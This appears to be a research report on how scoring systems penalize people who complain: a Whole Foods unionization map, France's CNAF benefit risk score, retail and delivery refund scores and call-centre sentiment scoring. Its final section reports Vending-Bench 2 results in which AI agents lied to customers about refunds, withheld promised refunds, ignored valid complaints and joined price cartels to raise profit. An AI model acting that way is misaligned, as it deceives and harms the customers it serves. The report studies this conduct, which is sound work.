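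The paper deliberately leaves out employers' side, and its first author took part in the Boston University campaign, so it is best read as a catalogue of accounts from workers, unions and leaked or legal documents. Nearly every example involves an employer that chose to use a tool against organizers. "Algorithmic unionbusting," which EPIC's *Who's Got the Power* (2026) defines as using workplace technology to identify, coerce or oust organizers, also involves a choice by the employer. This kind of research depends on someone having noticed the conduct and written about it, so it would probably miss a penalty that a model had learned.

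### The Whole Foods map

In April 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, a supermarket chain owned by Amazon, was scoring its 510 stores for the risk that their employees would unionize. Computer Weekly's *Amazon's Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts* says that Business Insider had seen documents about the tool and spoken to at least five people who knew of it. Most other coverage repeats Business Insider's report and doesn't independently confirm it.

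A separate leak, an Amazon memo requesting money for software to map about 40 data sets, gives some support. One data set was called "Whole Foods Market Activism/Unionization Efforts," according to Rutgers School of Management and Labor Relations' *Leaked confidential Amazon memo reveals new software track unions*. Whole Foods replied to the original story that it and most of its employees preferred a direct relationship, in a statement quoted by Moguldom. The map very likely existed, but how much each input counted is not public.

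Common Dreams (2020) quotes Business Insider's list of inputs, which numbered more than two dozen. Two of them recorded complaints or safety problems:

- calls to a human resources "tipline"
- violations recorded by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency

A forum post that copies part of the article, *Amazon-owned whole foods tracks employees with heat map tool*, says the map's inputs also included charges of labor-law violations filed with the NLRB and a log of organizing-related incidents. A forum copy is weak evidence, though both items would fit the map's purpose. The remaining inputs included staff turnover, racial diversity, distance to a union office and local unemployment.

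Such a score can affect people who never complained because it rates the whole store. Suppose five of a store's 100 employees call the tip line. The store's risk rating gets worse, and head office responds by cutting hours or bringing in stricter managers. All 100 employees are worse off, including the 95 who never called. Keeping the callers anonymous doesn't prevent this, since calculating the score requires only knowing which store they work at. Five US senators seem to have seen this problem. In a letter to the company's chief executive, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2020), they asked Whole Foods to conceal even which store a call came from.

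Through the OSHA input, employees could get worse treatment because their employer had broken safety law. A store-level penalty is also hard to detect, because comparing the five callers with their colleagues would show no difference. Anyone looking for it would have to compare whole stores.

No source shows that Whole Foods cut anyone's hours because of the map. The map's stated purpose was to direct resources to the stores with the highest need, according to The Daily Beast's *Whole Foods Tracks Stores at Risk of Unionizing With a Heat Map*. Those resources could be anti-union consultants or a new break room. Reiber and colleagues suggest that Amazon might replace staff faster or offer temporary improvements at such stores.

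It is also unknown whether a computer fitted the weights to past union drives or people chose them. According to Moguldom, low racial diversity counted as a sign of higher risk on the map, which could have come from a pattern in the data or somebody's theory. Either way, the company set out to predict organizing, so any use of complaints for that purpose was deliberate.

### Personnel decisions as training labels

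If a firm wants a model to recommend whom to dismiss, the easiest training data to get is the record of whom managers dismissed in the past. *Bias In, Bias Out* showed that a model that learns to predict a human decision also picks up the bias in it.

In a hypothetical warehouse, 200 workers have the same amount of idle time, and 50 of them have complained about their treatment. Their managers resent complaints and fire 20 of the 50 who complained (40%), but only 15 of the other 150 (10%). The managers record idle time as the reason for every firing.

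A model given only the workers' idle time can't distinguish complainants from the others, so it predicts the overall dismissal rate, 17.5%, for everyone. Now suppose the firm adds a count of how often each worker contacts human resources. Forty of the complainants do so often, as do 15 of the others. If the managers penalized complaints but ignored these contacts, the model will predict a 32% chance of dismissal for workers who contact human resources often and 12% for everyone else. A firm that recommends dismissal above 25% will now pick out 55 people, 40 of whom complained, even if the managers who held the grudge left years ago.

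The usual test of a model would not reveal the problem. Developers set aside some of the records and check how well the model predicts them. Those records come from the same managers, so a model that has learned to penalize complainants predicts the records better than one that hasn't.

In May 2026, NLRB judge Michael Silverstein ruled that Amazon had fired a worker at a San Francisco facility for union activity and ordered the company to reinstate him with back pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Must Rehire Man Fired for Union Activity, NLRB Judge Says* (2026). If that dismissal stayed in a training set as an ordinary firing, the model would treat the worker as an example of someone to dismiss. Amazon could correct that label because of the ruling, but most people who lose their jobs for complaining probably never get one.

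Some workers who complain are fired for other reasons, so deleting every complainant's dismissal record would not be a sound remedy. Law360's *Collins v. Amazon.com Services LLC* describes a worker who claimed that Amazon had fired him for reporting a homophobic slur. In February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois threw out the suit because the worker could not overcome evidence that Amazon had fired him for too much idle time. In a database, his dismissal might look the same as a retaliatory one that a manager had attributed to idle time.

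An old dismissal can also harm someone even if no AI model is involved. Human Resources Director's *Worker says Amazon fired her over leave dispute, blocked her rehire* describes a former employee's allegation that Amazon fired her in a dispute over medical leave and then refused to take her back. If a firm bars people it has dismissed, a simple list is enough to keep one manager's decision in effect.

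There is no public evidence that Amazon has trained a model on past dismissals, or that any model it uses has learned to penalize complainants. The productivity system described in the 2018 letter compared workers with set targets, which requires no training on earlier firings. To find out whether other systems have learned to penalize complainants, an outsider would need to know what each one predicts and which past decisions it was trained on. The current lawsuits are about fixed rules and individual decisions, so they may never reveal that information.

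## France's benefit risk score: contact and corrections as warning signs

France's national family benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), gives each of the roughly 13.8 million households that receive its benefits a monthly score for the risk of a large overpayment. Local offices use the scores to choose whom to check. CNAF has put the score's weights on its website, whereas a court had to order Glovo's Italian company to disclose how much each part of its much smaller courier scoring system counts. Older versions of CNAF's score took account of how people contacted the fund. The version in use since January 2026 raises some people's risk scores if they correct income figures that they think are wrong.

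A check can be a request for documents or a home visit. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes inspectors who arrive unannounced, question neighbors, go through bank records and count toothbrushes to work out how many people live in a home. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the score led to 166,000 checks in 2024, a third of them on site. The score prompted less than 1% of all the fund's checks, most of which are automatic data comparisons, but 46% of the on-site ones. About 7% of the checks it prompted ended in a finding of fraud.

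### How the score works

CNAF fits the score with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome is an overpayment totaling at least €600 and lasting at least six months. Lighthouse Reports gives the figure as €600 a month, but CNAF's note is clear that it is a total. CNAF used this target for the model it built in 2018 and kept it for the new one.

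The training data come from an annual survey in which inspectors check 6,000 randomly chosen files. For the new model, CNAF combined two years of the survey, or 12,000 files, 18% of which had an overpayment that met the target. The regression then gave each feature a weight, positive if the feature was associated with such overpayments and negative if it was associated with their absence.

To score a household, a program adds up the weights of its features and a constant. The sum is a raw score $z$, which the program turns into a probability:

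$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Lighthouse Reports found 33 variables, with more than 100 possible values in total, in the model that CNAF used from 2014 to 2020. The weights ranged from −0.81 to +0.89. A raw score of 0 gives a probability of 50%.

The odds of an outcome are $p/(1-p)$, the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Here the odds equal $e^z$, so adding a weight $w$ to the raw score $z$ multiplies them by $e^w$, which is the feature's odds ratio. If the other features stay the same, an odds ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged and an odds ratio of 2 doubles them.

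Inspectors get a list of files in descending order of score. They can depart from it, for example to plan a sensible route for home visits, but the order strongly affects who gets checked. *Mémoire en réplique*, a court brief from the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and its allies, quotes CNAF's own figures, which show that inspectors checked 28% of people with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 within a year, and 63% of those with scores above 0.9.

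### Emails, logins and visits in the older model

Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Le Monde obtained the full code of the models that CNAF used between 2010 and 2020. Besides income and family circumstances, the 2014 model used data on people's dealings with the fund over the previous 18 months. La Quadrature du Net names four such variables from the lists for the 2010 and 2014 models:

- the number of days on which the recipient logged in to the website
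- the number of months since a contact with reception
- the number of months since the last email
- the number of emails

Judging by their names, these variables count contacts regardless of subject, so an email disputing a missing payment would count the same as one with a payslip attached. Any of the four could therefore serve as a proxy for contesting, as visits to the earnings page did in the hypothetical firm.

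The score varied strangely with the number of months since the recipient's last email. Lighthouse Reports found that it went down if the email was less than two months old, up if it was three to four months old, and down again at five months. If a recipient emailed in January to dispute a payment and was still waiting for an answer in April, her email would raise her score, and writing again would lower it.

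This could decide whether someone was checked. Lighthouse Reports put the cutoff at about 0.6, because 89% of the people the model flagged scored at least that high. In its example, a recipient with a score of 0.52 is safe until three months after her last email, when she becomes at risk of being flagged. The variable has to multiply her odds by about 1.4 to move her score from 0.52 to 0.6.

A recent email lowered the score, but so did five months of silence. This pattern doesn't fit a simple penalty on contact, which would raise the score most just after an email and then fade, or a simple reward for staying in touch. Chance could explain it, since a regression with more than 100 categories will usually pick up some accidents of its sample. So could the benefit calendar, because some recipients have to declare their income every three months and the age of their last email may indicate where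 they are in that cycle. Lighthouse Reports could not establish how CNAF had chosen the cutoffs.

La Quadrature du Net's *Family Branch of the French Welfare System* (2022) had claimed more simply that "having many interactions with the CAF" (the local benefits office) raised the score. The group did not yet have the code, so it relied on official reports and academic research, and it admitted that it didn't know exactly how the type of contact affected the score. Its claim could still be true of the older models, because the number of emails and the age of the last one are separate variables. Someone who writes every month always has a recent email, which lowers her score, but the number of her emails might raise it. The group now publishes the code. Its campaign page, La Quadrature du Net's *CAF*, lists appointments and logins among the data the score uses, but its examples of what makes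 a score worse are factors such as low income, unemployment and high rent.

CNAF told the court that its variables were by nature directly linked to the score's purpose. The plaintiffs answered that the four contact variables rested on little more than a possible correlation with overpayments. The plaintiffs seem right, and this is how a fitted model could come to penalize people who contest decisions, because nobody needs a reason for the weight it gives a variable. But the evidence from the email variable doesn't show that CNAF's model penalized them.

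Much less is known about the model that CNAF used from the end of 2019 until the end of 2025. The fund released the model's code with most variable names blacked out. La Quadrature du Net asked for a full version on 28 January 2026.

### Corrections in the 2026 model

For the new model, CNAF excluded past checks, past litigation and what it calls behavioral data, such as logins, phone calls and exchanges of supporting documents. A recipient who phones every week, or who took the fund to court last year, should therefore get the same score as someone with an otherwise identical file who did neither. CNAF presents these exclusions as part of an ethical approach to design, and they remove the most obvious ways the score could penalize complainants. A footnote mentions one exception.

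The exception concerns the income declarations that people who receive France's minimum income benefit or its in-work benefit have to file every three months. Since March 2025 (October 2024 in five areas), the form has come prefilled with figures that the fund gets from employers' payroll reports and from other agencies. Recipients can change any figure they think is wrong. An expert unit run by the agencies for pensions and social contributions reviews some of these corrections.

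The new model raises a recipient's score if three things are true of the past 12 months:

- The recipient lowered the prefilled income in at least two declarations.
- The reductions averaged more than €150 a month.
- The expert unit did not review them.

The odds ratio is 2.9. A recipient with the sample's average risk of 18% has odds of 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22. Multiplying by 2.9 gives odds of 0.64, which correspond to a risk of 0.64/1.64, or about 39%, roughly double the original risk. A recipient already at 40% would go to 66%. CNAF's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), the minutes of the fund's ethics committee, describes the risk itself as multiplied by 2.9, which is close to true only when the risk is very small.

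For now the effect is a little weaker, because the score is an average of two models. The first has 17 variables and covers the months before prefilling began. The second, the only one that includes corrections, has 11 and covers the months since. CNAF weights each model by how many of the past 24 months it covers, so the penalty for corrections grows every month until March 2027, even though the weights within each model stay the same. If both models had put a recipient at 18% before corrections, the corrections would have raised her to about 27% in January 2026, when the second model covered 10 of the 24 months. They would raise her to about 36% in December 2026, when it covers 21, and to the full 39% from March 2027.

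Only one other feature in the second model raises the score as much as corrections do. CNAF's note lists each feature's odds ratio alongside figures from the sample:

| Feature in the second model | Odds ratio | Share of files with the feature | Share of those files with a target overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated, unreviewed downward corrections | 2.9 | 5% | 48% |
| Benefits above €1,400 a month | 2.9 | 5% | 33% |
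| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.6 | 7% | 42% |
| Child over 19 in the household | 2.1 | 6% | 32% |
| Self-employed work in the past 24 months | 1.8 | 2% | 44% |
| Income of at least twice the minimum wage | 0.4 | 20% | 4% |
| File managed by a guardian | 0.3 | 3% | 6% |

### Mistake or objection?

CNAF has a good argument for including corrections. In the sample, 48% of the files with this feature had a target overpayment, compared with 16% of the others. Those rates alone give an odds ratio of about 4.8. The model's figure is lower because it attributes part of the difference to other features of the same files.

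A mistaken correction can itself cause an overpayment, whereas a login is at most a sign that something may be wrong with a file. Someone who wrongly deducts €150 a month from their income in two quarterly declarations understates it by €900 over six months, which could be enough to produce an overpayment that meets the target. CNAF says it set the conditions to match the target for this reason, and that such corrections may come from confusion about which income to declare.

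The model's objective also counts in CNAF's favor. It predicts overpayments, and a recipient who argues with the fund all year and is right every time adds nothing to them. The hypothetical firm's model predicted costs that included staff time spent on disputes, so its objective favored marking down people who disputed things.

But recipients also use corrections to contest wrong data. At the October 2025 meeting of the ethics committee, CNAF said that corrections were very rare and usually mistaken. It also conceded that the prefilled figures sometimes contain errors, mostly because information arrives late, and that recipients' corrections are one way to fix them.

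Suppose an employer reports €1,400 a month for a worker who earned €1,200. If she doesn't correct the figure, she may lose some of her benefit, and the corrections variable has no effect on her score. If she corrects it in two declarations, as the procedure allows, and the unit doesn't review them, the variable multiplies her odds by 2.9, just as it would for someone who misread the form or lied.

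Of the files with this feature, 52% had no overpayment that met the target. Some of those people had probably made smaller or shorter mistakes, but the model scores all of them as more likely to have been overpaid, much as the hypothetical firm's model marked down the 90 frequent openers who had never complained.

The condition about review makes this harder to defend. If two recipients make the same correction with the same evidence and the unit reviews only one, the recipient whose correction wasn't reviewed gets the higher score. She has no obvious way to make the unit review it. The rule is sensible in one respect, because a reviewed correction is settled and no longer carries much risk. But when the unit doesn't review a correction, the recipient may face a check of her whole file, which can go back two years, although a review would only have to settle the disputed income.

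The way CNAF arrived at the figure of 2.9 is also a problem. The sample covers October 2021 to March 2023, and prefilling began in October 2024, so nobody in the sample had ever corrected a prefilled form. CNAF instead estimated the effect from payroll data, by looking for people who had declared less than their employers reported. Those people had filled in an empty form, and many may simply have forgotten something or copied the wrong line of a payslip. Someone who sees the employer's figure and changes it has made a deliberate choice. Such people could be right more often than the people in the sample, or dishonest more often, and CNAF can't determine which from this sample.

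The two groups may differ, since the feature applied to 5% of the files in the sample, whereas CNAF told its committee that real corrections are very rare. Many of the people behind the 48% figure would probably have accepted the prefilled income if they had seen it.

The exemption for reviewed corrections can't have come from the sample either, because it contained no corrections to review. CNAF staff chose that rule, just as they chose to make an exception to their ban on behavioral data. The case therefore doesn't fit learned retaliation well, because staff knowingly chose the variable and published it, and the regression set only its weight.

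Prince and Schwarcz's test, which asks why a feature is useful, supports the same conclusion. If the model had data on which declarations were wrong, also including whether they had been corrected would probably improve its predictions little. The model is using corrections as a proxy for mistakes, and the harm to people who were right is a side effect, though this doesn't change the score of the worker whose employer reported the wrong salary.

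CNAF could largely settle the question by checking a random sample of real corrections and counting how many were justified. It has said that most are mistaken but gave no figure. The fund plans to monitor whether the new model leads to more checks on particular groups, but people who correct their prefilled income are not among them. Its list covers seven characteristics protected by discrimination law, such as sex, age and disability, plus students and the self-employed. Because the weights are public, anyone can score the same file with and without the corrections, as journalists did with other features in the welfare model of the Dutch city of Rotterdam. That test shows how much a correction raises a recipient's risk score, but it doesn't show how often the recipient was right.

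### Random checks and frozen weights

CNAF's design avoids the feedback loop in which a model learns from the results of its own decisions. Suppose 100 people have corrected their income and 100 have not, and 20 in each group have been overpaid. A model rates the first group as riskier, so inspectors check 80 of them and only 10 of the others. They find 16 overpayments in the first group and 2 in the second. If the fund then retrained the model on these results and treated unchecked files as correct, people who made corrections would look eight times as risky as the others, even though both groups were overpaid at the same rate.

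In the random survey, a file's score doesn't affect whether inspectors check it. Inspectors would find overpayments in about 20% of both groups, so a new model would learn that corrections don't predict overpayments.

Random selection may also keep inspectors' expectations from biasing the data. In a study commissioned by CNAF and quoted by La Quadrature du Net, Vincent Dubois found that inspectors tended to treat selection by the score as a presumption of fraud. If they search those files harder, they will find more, and a model trained on their findings would overestimate the risk in similar files.

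The second safeguard is that CNAF freezes the weights for several years and does not update them with the results of checks. CNAF says this rules out feedback loops. It does prevent the score's own results from changing the weights, but it also means that a wrong weight can last a long time. The data behind the 2018 model ended in March 2017, and CNAF used that model until the end of 2025, through reforms of two of the benefits it covered. If 2.9 is too high, it may affect recipients' scores for years.

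One kind of feedback loop could survive both safeguards, because it works by changing what recipients do. Suppose 100 people correct their income, 48 of them wrongly. People then hear that corrections attract inspectors, and half of the 52 who were right decide that the money isn't worth a home visit. Of the 74 people who still make corrections, 48 are wrong, or 65%. A perfectly random survey would measure this rate accurately, and the next model would give corrections a larger weight. There is no evidence that this has happened, and few recipients are likely to have read a technical annex. But the weights are now public, and advice groups may well tell people about them.

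A check can benefit the recipient. Of more than 700,000 checks that the score had prompted since 2019, 35% ended with the household repaying money and 17% with the fund owing the household money, according to figures CNAF gave Lighthouse Reports. Someone who was right about her income could end up receiving money, but she would still have to go through the check, and inspectors might find an unrelated mistake in her file.

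### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, 15 organizations led by La Quadrature du Net asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to abolish the score. They argue that it discriminates against poor people, single parents and other protected groups, that it uses far more personal data than its purpose justifies, and that it breaks the European Union's rule against fully automated decisions. In October 2025, the Défenseure des droits, France's rights ombudsperson, told the court that CNAF had not shown that there was no indirect discrimination.

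The plaintiffs' best new evidence is an October 2025 study by CNAF's statistics department. For both the old and new models, it compared the 5% of households with the highest scores to all recipients in 2024. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) lists the groups over-represented in the top 5% under the new model, including single parents (especially women), unemployed people, people on several benefits and households with a member from outside the EU. The new model doesn't use sex or nationality, so other features must be correlated with them.

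CNAF replied that the study was not reliable or significant. The plaintiffs find this surprising, since CNAF did the study itself and covered every recipient. They add that checks prompted by the score reached only about 1.9% of households in 2021, so the top 5% should include almost everyone inspectors check. That seems a fair answer about reliability, but over-representation does not prove discrimination in law, because CNAF can still try to justify it.

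CNAF justifies the score by saying that some benefits are more complicated than others and produce more mistakes. It says that the score focuses on people with low incomes because their benefits depend on income that often changes, and that people with no income would face more checks if the fund chose files at random. It defends looking only for overpayments by saying that 90% of underpayments get corrected within two years anyway, compared with 40% of overpayments. It also says that it has too few inspectors to do without targeting.

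The two sides also disagree about who decides to check a recipient. CNAF says inspectors do, and points out that 37% of people with scores above 0.9 had no check within a year. The plaintiffs say the score itself is the decision. They quote November 2025 minutes of the fund's ethics committee, according to which inspectors check nearly all files in the top 1%. If the court agrees with the plaintiffs, software has in effect selected any recipient whose corrections push her into that group.

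None of this puts the corrections variable directly before the court. In their brief of 30 January 2026, the plaintiffs review the new model and object to its use of benefits, income, children and unstable work, but they do not list corrections. The anti-discrimination law they rely on protects people on grounds such as sex, disability, union activity and economic vulnerability, but not for disputing an agency's figures.

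CNAF published the code of the new model on 15 January 2026, after years of refusing to release the version in use. Five days later the coalition, by then 25 organizations, said this was not enough and urged the French judges to send the case to the EU's top court, whose decision would apply across Europe. According to ENAR's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement from one of the new members, the written phase was due to close at the end of January, and the coalition expected a public hearing in the spring. The plaintiffs want the court to abolish the whole score. If it does, the penalty for corrections will end too, without a ruling on whether that penalty was fair.

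## Customers who ask for refunds

Many shops and delivery apps score customers on how often they ask for refunds. The scores are meant to stop fraud, but asking for a refund is also the normal way to complain about a faulty purchase, so they can penalize people who complain with good reason. Unlike CNAF, these companies generally treat the weights in their scores as trade secrets.

### How return and refund scores work

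The best-documented system belongs to The Retail Equation. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the company's website listed 39 of the top 100 retailers as clients, and that Best Buy's use of the system had caused controversy. When a shopper brings something back, the shop sends the details of the return to software that compares them with the shopper's history and replies within milliseconds. Appriss Retail, which sells the service, lists the possible answers as approved, warned and declined. *Many Unhappy Returns*, an academic article on retail, says the system appeals to retailers because they once had to choose between strict rules for everybody and the uneven judgment of shop staff.

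In a notice to consumers, The Retail Equation (2022) says retailers can have it process returns, exchanges, adjustments after a sale and re-shipments, in stores and online. Some of these transactions begin with a mistake by the shop. A customer usually needs a re-shipment because the first order got lost or arrived broken.

A shopper who gets a low rating may be unable to return goods to that retailer for a period. She can ask for a report of the data behind the decision and file an inquiry if it contains errors, but The Retail Equation can't override the refusal or pay the refund, because the retailer makes the final decision. The Retail Equation's *Was your return denied?* says the software uses only her history at that one retailer and that the company doesn't share data with lenders or employers. A refused return therefore shouldn't hurt her credit record. US credit law protects people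 who dispute bills in good faith, but it probably doesn't help her.

The Retail Equation advises shoppers who want to avoid a refusal to make fewer of these transactions, keep the amounts smaller and return things on time. A customer whose purchases keep breaking can cut down on these transactions only by keeping broken goods or shopping elsewhere.

Appriss Retail says its software refuses only extreme cases, about 1%, and claims in its sales material that the service cuts the value of returns by 8.2%. If refusing 1% of shoppers produced that whole reduction, those shoppers would have to return about eight times as much as the average customer. That is possible, since the software looks for outliers. Some of the reduction could also come from people who return less after a warning, and the 8.2% figure doesn't show whether they were fraudsters who gave up or customers who kept faulty products.

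Shoppers have sued over such refusals. *What’s Your ‘Risk Score’?*, a ClassAction.org article last updated in August 2021, describes a lawsuit alleging that The Retail Equation's scores had falsely labeled people as fraudsters. The allegation concerns the scores' accuracy, and it would matter even if the software did not tend to penalize complaints.

On 24 June 2019, a California consumer group asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate the whole industry. The complaint, #REPRESENT's *Secret Surveillance Scoring* (2019), said that companies used hidden scores to charge some people more, give some people better service and refuse some people's returns. Gizmodo's *The 'Surveillance Scores' Companies Use to Rip You Off* reports that the complaint named 11 US firms that supplied scores and dozens of businesses that used them. The group argued that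 the practice broke the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business conduct. The FTC had not commented when The Mercury News published *FTC urged to probe 'secret surveillance scores' used against shoppers* (2019). The main charge, secret and unequal treatment, is broader than penalizing customers for complaining and doesn't establish that companies did so.

Reporter Kashmir Hill then asked scoring firms for their files on her. According to TechNewsWorld's *Data Brokers’ Secret Scores Can Cripple Consumers*, Sift, which rates how far online businesses can trust their customers, gives people their files on request. Four other firms, including The Retail Equation, said they would do the same, but one of the four, Kustomer, referred Hill to its clients instead. A customer can find errors in a list of her past transactions, but without the weights used in her score, she can't tell how much each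 refund claim counted against her.

Delivery platforms disclose less. In an interview published by Uber, members of the Uber Eats risk team describe fraud rules and machine-learning models that assess customers' activity in real time. The weight those models give to past refund claims is not public, so the interview is evidence that a delivery platform scores its users for fraud, but not that it penalizes them for claiming refunds.

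The software has since become common. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites research by the National Retail Federation, a trade group, in which 85% of retailers said they used AI or machine learning to fight return fraud. The same research put fraudulent returns at 9% of the total, so about 91% were honest. Fraud seems to be rising. In *How Food Delivery Fraud Happens and What Platforms Can Do About It*, Bureau, a company that sells fraud detection, quotes a 2026 survey in which 57% of merchants had seen more abuse of refunds or other policies. In a survey quoted by the Daily Dot, 52% of British and 45% of American consumers admitted to abusing a retailer's policies in the past year.

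AI has also made false claims easier to support. The Modems' *AI Food Scam Fraud Is Hitting Deliveroo, Uber Eats and Local Restaurants* describes customers who edit photos to make burgers look raw or to add flies to a meal. This harms honest customers too, because a company that can trust photos less has to rely more on the customer's record. The Daily Dot reports that DoorDash refused a refund to a customer who had photographed a squirrel eating the fries from a delivery bag, but doesn't mention whether a score played any part.

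### Counting claims without counting faults

Kory Lau, who owns a restaurant in Georgia, says in Restaurant Business' *Restaurants say they're bearing the brunt of delivery chargebacks* that delivery apps charged him hundreds of dollars a month for orders that never arrived. He blames drivers who steal the food. Each of those orders presumably also left a refund claim on a customer's record. If the record doesn't include what went wrong, an honest customer whose deliveries often go missing looks the same as one who makes false claims.

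*Protecting against customer fraud in delivery* (2026), Fooderise's guide for restaurants, makes this mistake when it advises that a customer who complains three times in a month is probably committing fraud. Uber Eats and Deliveroo may not use this rule, but it is simple enough to test with numbers.

Suppose 10,000 customers each place 20 orders a month, and honest customers claim a refund whenever an order goes wrong. For 9,000 of them, 3% of orders go wrong. Another 900 live where drivers get lost or near a careless restaurant, and 15% of their orders go wrong. The last 100 are dishonest and always make at least three claims. If faults occur at random, the three-complaint rule gives these results:

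| Customers | Number | Chance of three or more claims | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, well served | 9,000 | 2% | 189 |
| Honest, badly served | 900 | 60% | 536 |
| Dishonest | 100 | 100% | 100 |

The rule flags 825 people, and 725 of them are honest. Badly served customers make up 9% of all customers but 65% of those flagged. Frequent claims are still evidence of dishonesty, since 12% of flagged customers are cheats, compared with 1% of all customers. A statistical model trained on proven frauds would therefore be right, by the usual tests, to give claims a positive weight.

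The remedy is to compare each customer's claims with the number of faults she should have expected. Three claims in 20 orders are normal for a badly served customer, who should expect three faults, but five times the normal number for a well-served customer, who should expect 0.6. A platform can estimate these rates from the claims of other people who used the same restaurants and drivers. This works less well when the problem is at the customer's own address, such as a thief in the lobby, unless her neighbors order too.

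Refusing the claims can start another feedback loop. Customers who learn that claims are useless stop making them or leave, so the number of claims falls, just as it would if the platform had deterred fraud.

A fixed limit of three complaints ignores the reasons for them, just as Deliveroo's count of missed sessions ignored why riders missed them. A fitted model can make the same error if it has no data on faults.

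### When complaining pays

Most people who ask for a refund probably don't suffer for it. Fooderise complains that platforms often pay refund claims automatically, and The Modems says generous refunds helped delivery apps grow so fast. Subscription companies often offer discounts to customers who threaten to cancel, so people who never object can pay more than people who do.

Strict return policies also cost retailers money. According to Appriss Retail's *Engage In-Store Return Authorization*, more than half of consumers have decided against buying from a retailer because of its return policy. In the research quoted by the Daily Dot, 16% had stopped buying from brands that made refunds stricter. Both figures come from companies with a product to sell, and people's answers in a survey may not match what they do. Appriss also has a reason to exaggerate how much customers dislike strict policies,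 because it sells a way to be strict with only a few of them.

To see why both things happen, suppose the platform in the refund example earns $2 on each order before refunds, and each refund costs it $15.

| Monthly result per customer | Honest, well served | Honest, badly served |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings on 20 orders | $40 | $40 |
| Average refunds | $9 | $45 |
| Net result | $31 | −$5 |

The well-served customer is worth $372 a year to the platform, so paying her a $15 refund is profitable if refusing it would raise the chance that she leaves by more than about 4 percentage points. The badly served customer costs the platform $5 a month, so a system that maximizes profit would refuse her claims or close her account, even though she is as honest as the well-served customer. She too would be worth $31 a month if the platform fixed whatever was spoiling her orders, but a refund score does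 not include that option.

If the restaurant pays for the refunds, as Lau says he does, each customer is worth $40 a month to the platform, which has good reason to approve both customers' claims. The restaurant would rather see them refused, and Fooderise advises restaurants to report frequent complainants. Whether complaining helps or hurts a customer therefore depends heavily on who pays for the refund, and then on how much future business the payer would lose by refusing. A monopoly that pays for refunds itself has little reason to be generous, even to a customer who claims once a year.

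Evidence that firms usually pay refunds doesn't rule out a penalty for a minority of customers. By Appriss's own figures, 99% of shoppers get their returns without trouble. The average experience of complaining could remain good even if most of the other 1% were honest people with bad luck.

### Angry callers and the pay of call-centre staff

The person who answers a customer's call about a refund may have a score too. In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) report on British call centres in telecoms and finance. Their November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers found that 81.3% of agents in these sectors worked under constant voice recording. This typically includes sentiment analysis, in which software rates the emotional tone of a conversation. Union representatives from eight call centres told them that these measures could change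 the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. For someone who usually earns £200 a month in variable pay, that would be a change of up to £80.

Some representatives saw their scores drop without explanation after the software arrived. Developers and managers usually assured staff that it analyzed only the technical content of calls, but many representatives suspected that it also judged tone or reacted to accents. In some workplaces, representatives can ask a manager to review a badly scored call, while in others a review is hard to get.

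If a caller's anger lowers an agent's score, agents have a reason to avoid angry callers, many of whom are complaining. Agents can seldom choose who calls, but they may be able to transfer a difficult caller or hurry the call to an end. Complainants would then get worse service even though no software had scored them. This is an inference from the incentives, and Pannini and Benassi report no test of whether agents avoid angry callers.

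The incentive could also work in the complainant's favor. An agent who can give refunds may give one quickly to calm the caller and protect the score, whereas an agent who can only apologize has more to gain from passing the call on. If managers are right that only technical content counts, the caller's anger shouldn't matter much either way.

An angry caller has the same expected effect on an agent's average score whether a supervisor samples a few calls or software scores them all. If a supervisor judges 10 of an agent's 1,000 monthly calls, a bad call has a 1% chance of being sampled and then counts for a tenth of the average, so its expected weight is a thousandth. Software that scores all 1,000 calls gives it that weight every time. But the software may be scoring something different, because a supervisor who listens to an angry caller can tell that the agent didn't cause the problem,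 and the software may not. To find out whether the new scores have changed how agents behave, a researcher could compare how often agents transferred angry callers before and after a call centre introduced the scores.

### A simulated vending business

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, shows what can happen when an AI agent handles refunds. The model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers, bargains by email, sets prices and answers customers, who can write at any time to demand refunds. In the prompt, Andon Labs tells the model that its primary goal is profit and that the company will judge it solely on its final bank balance.

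The best-known incident occurred in February 2026 and involved Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the website Claude World, a customer named Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar, and the model promised her a $3.50 refund but never sent it, reasoning that "every dollar counts." Inc. gives the same sum and quotes Andon Labs as saying the model had been "lying to customers about refunds." The refund was less than 0.05% of the model's average final balance of $8,018.

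Andon Labs found that later models also refused refunds. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted on 24 September, covers six solo runs of each model. It reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused customers' refunds and that Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused most of them. Opus 5.5 also considered colluding with competitors about thirty times but rejected the idea each time. This was an improvement on its predecessor, Opus 5, which had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against other models. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 also ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

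| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Ignored complaints that merited refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Promised a refund and withheld it |

GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, earned the most without lying, so a model can do well in this test without deceiving customers. Andon's post doesn't include how often Astra paid refunds. Honesty doesn't guarantee a high score, though. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less.

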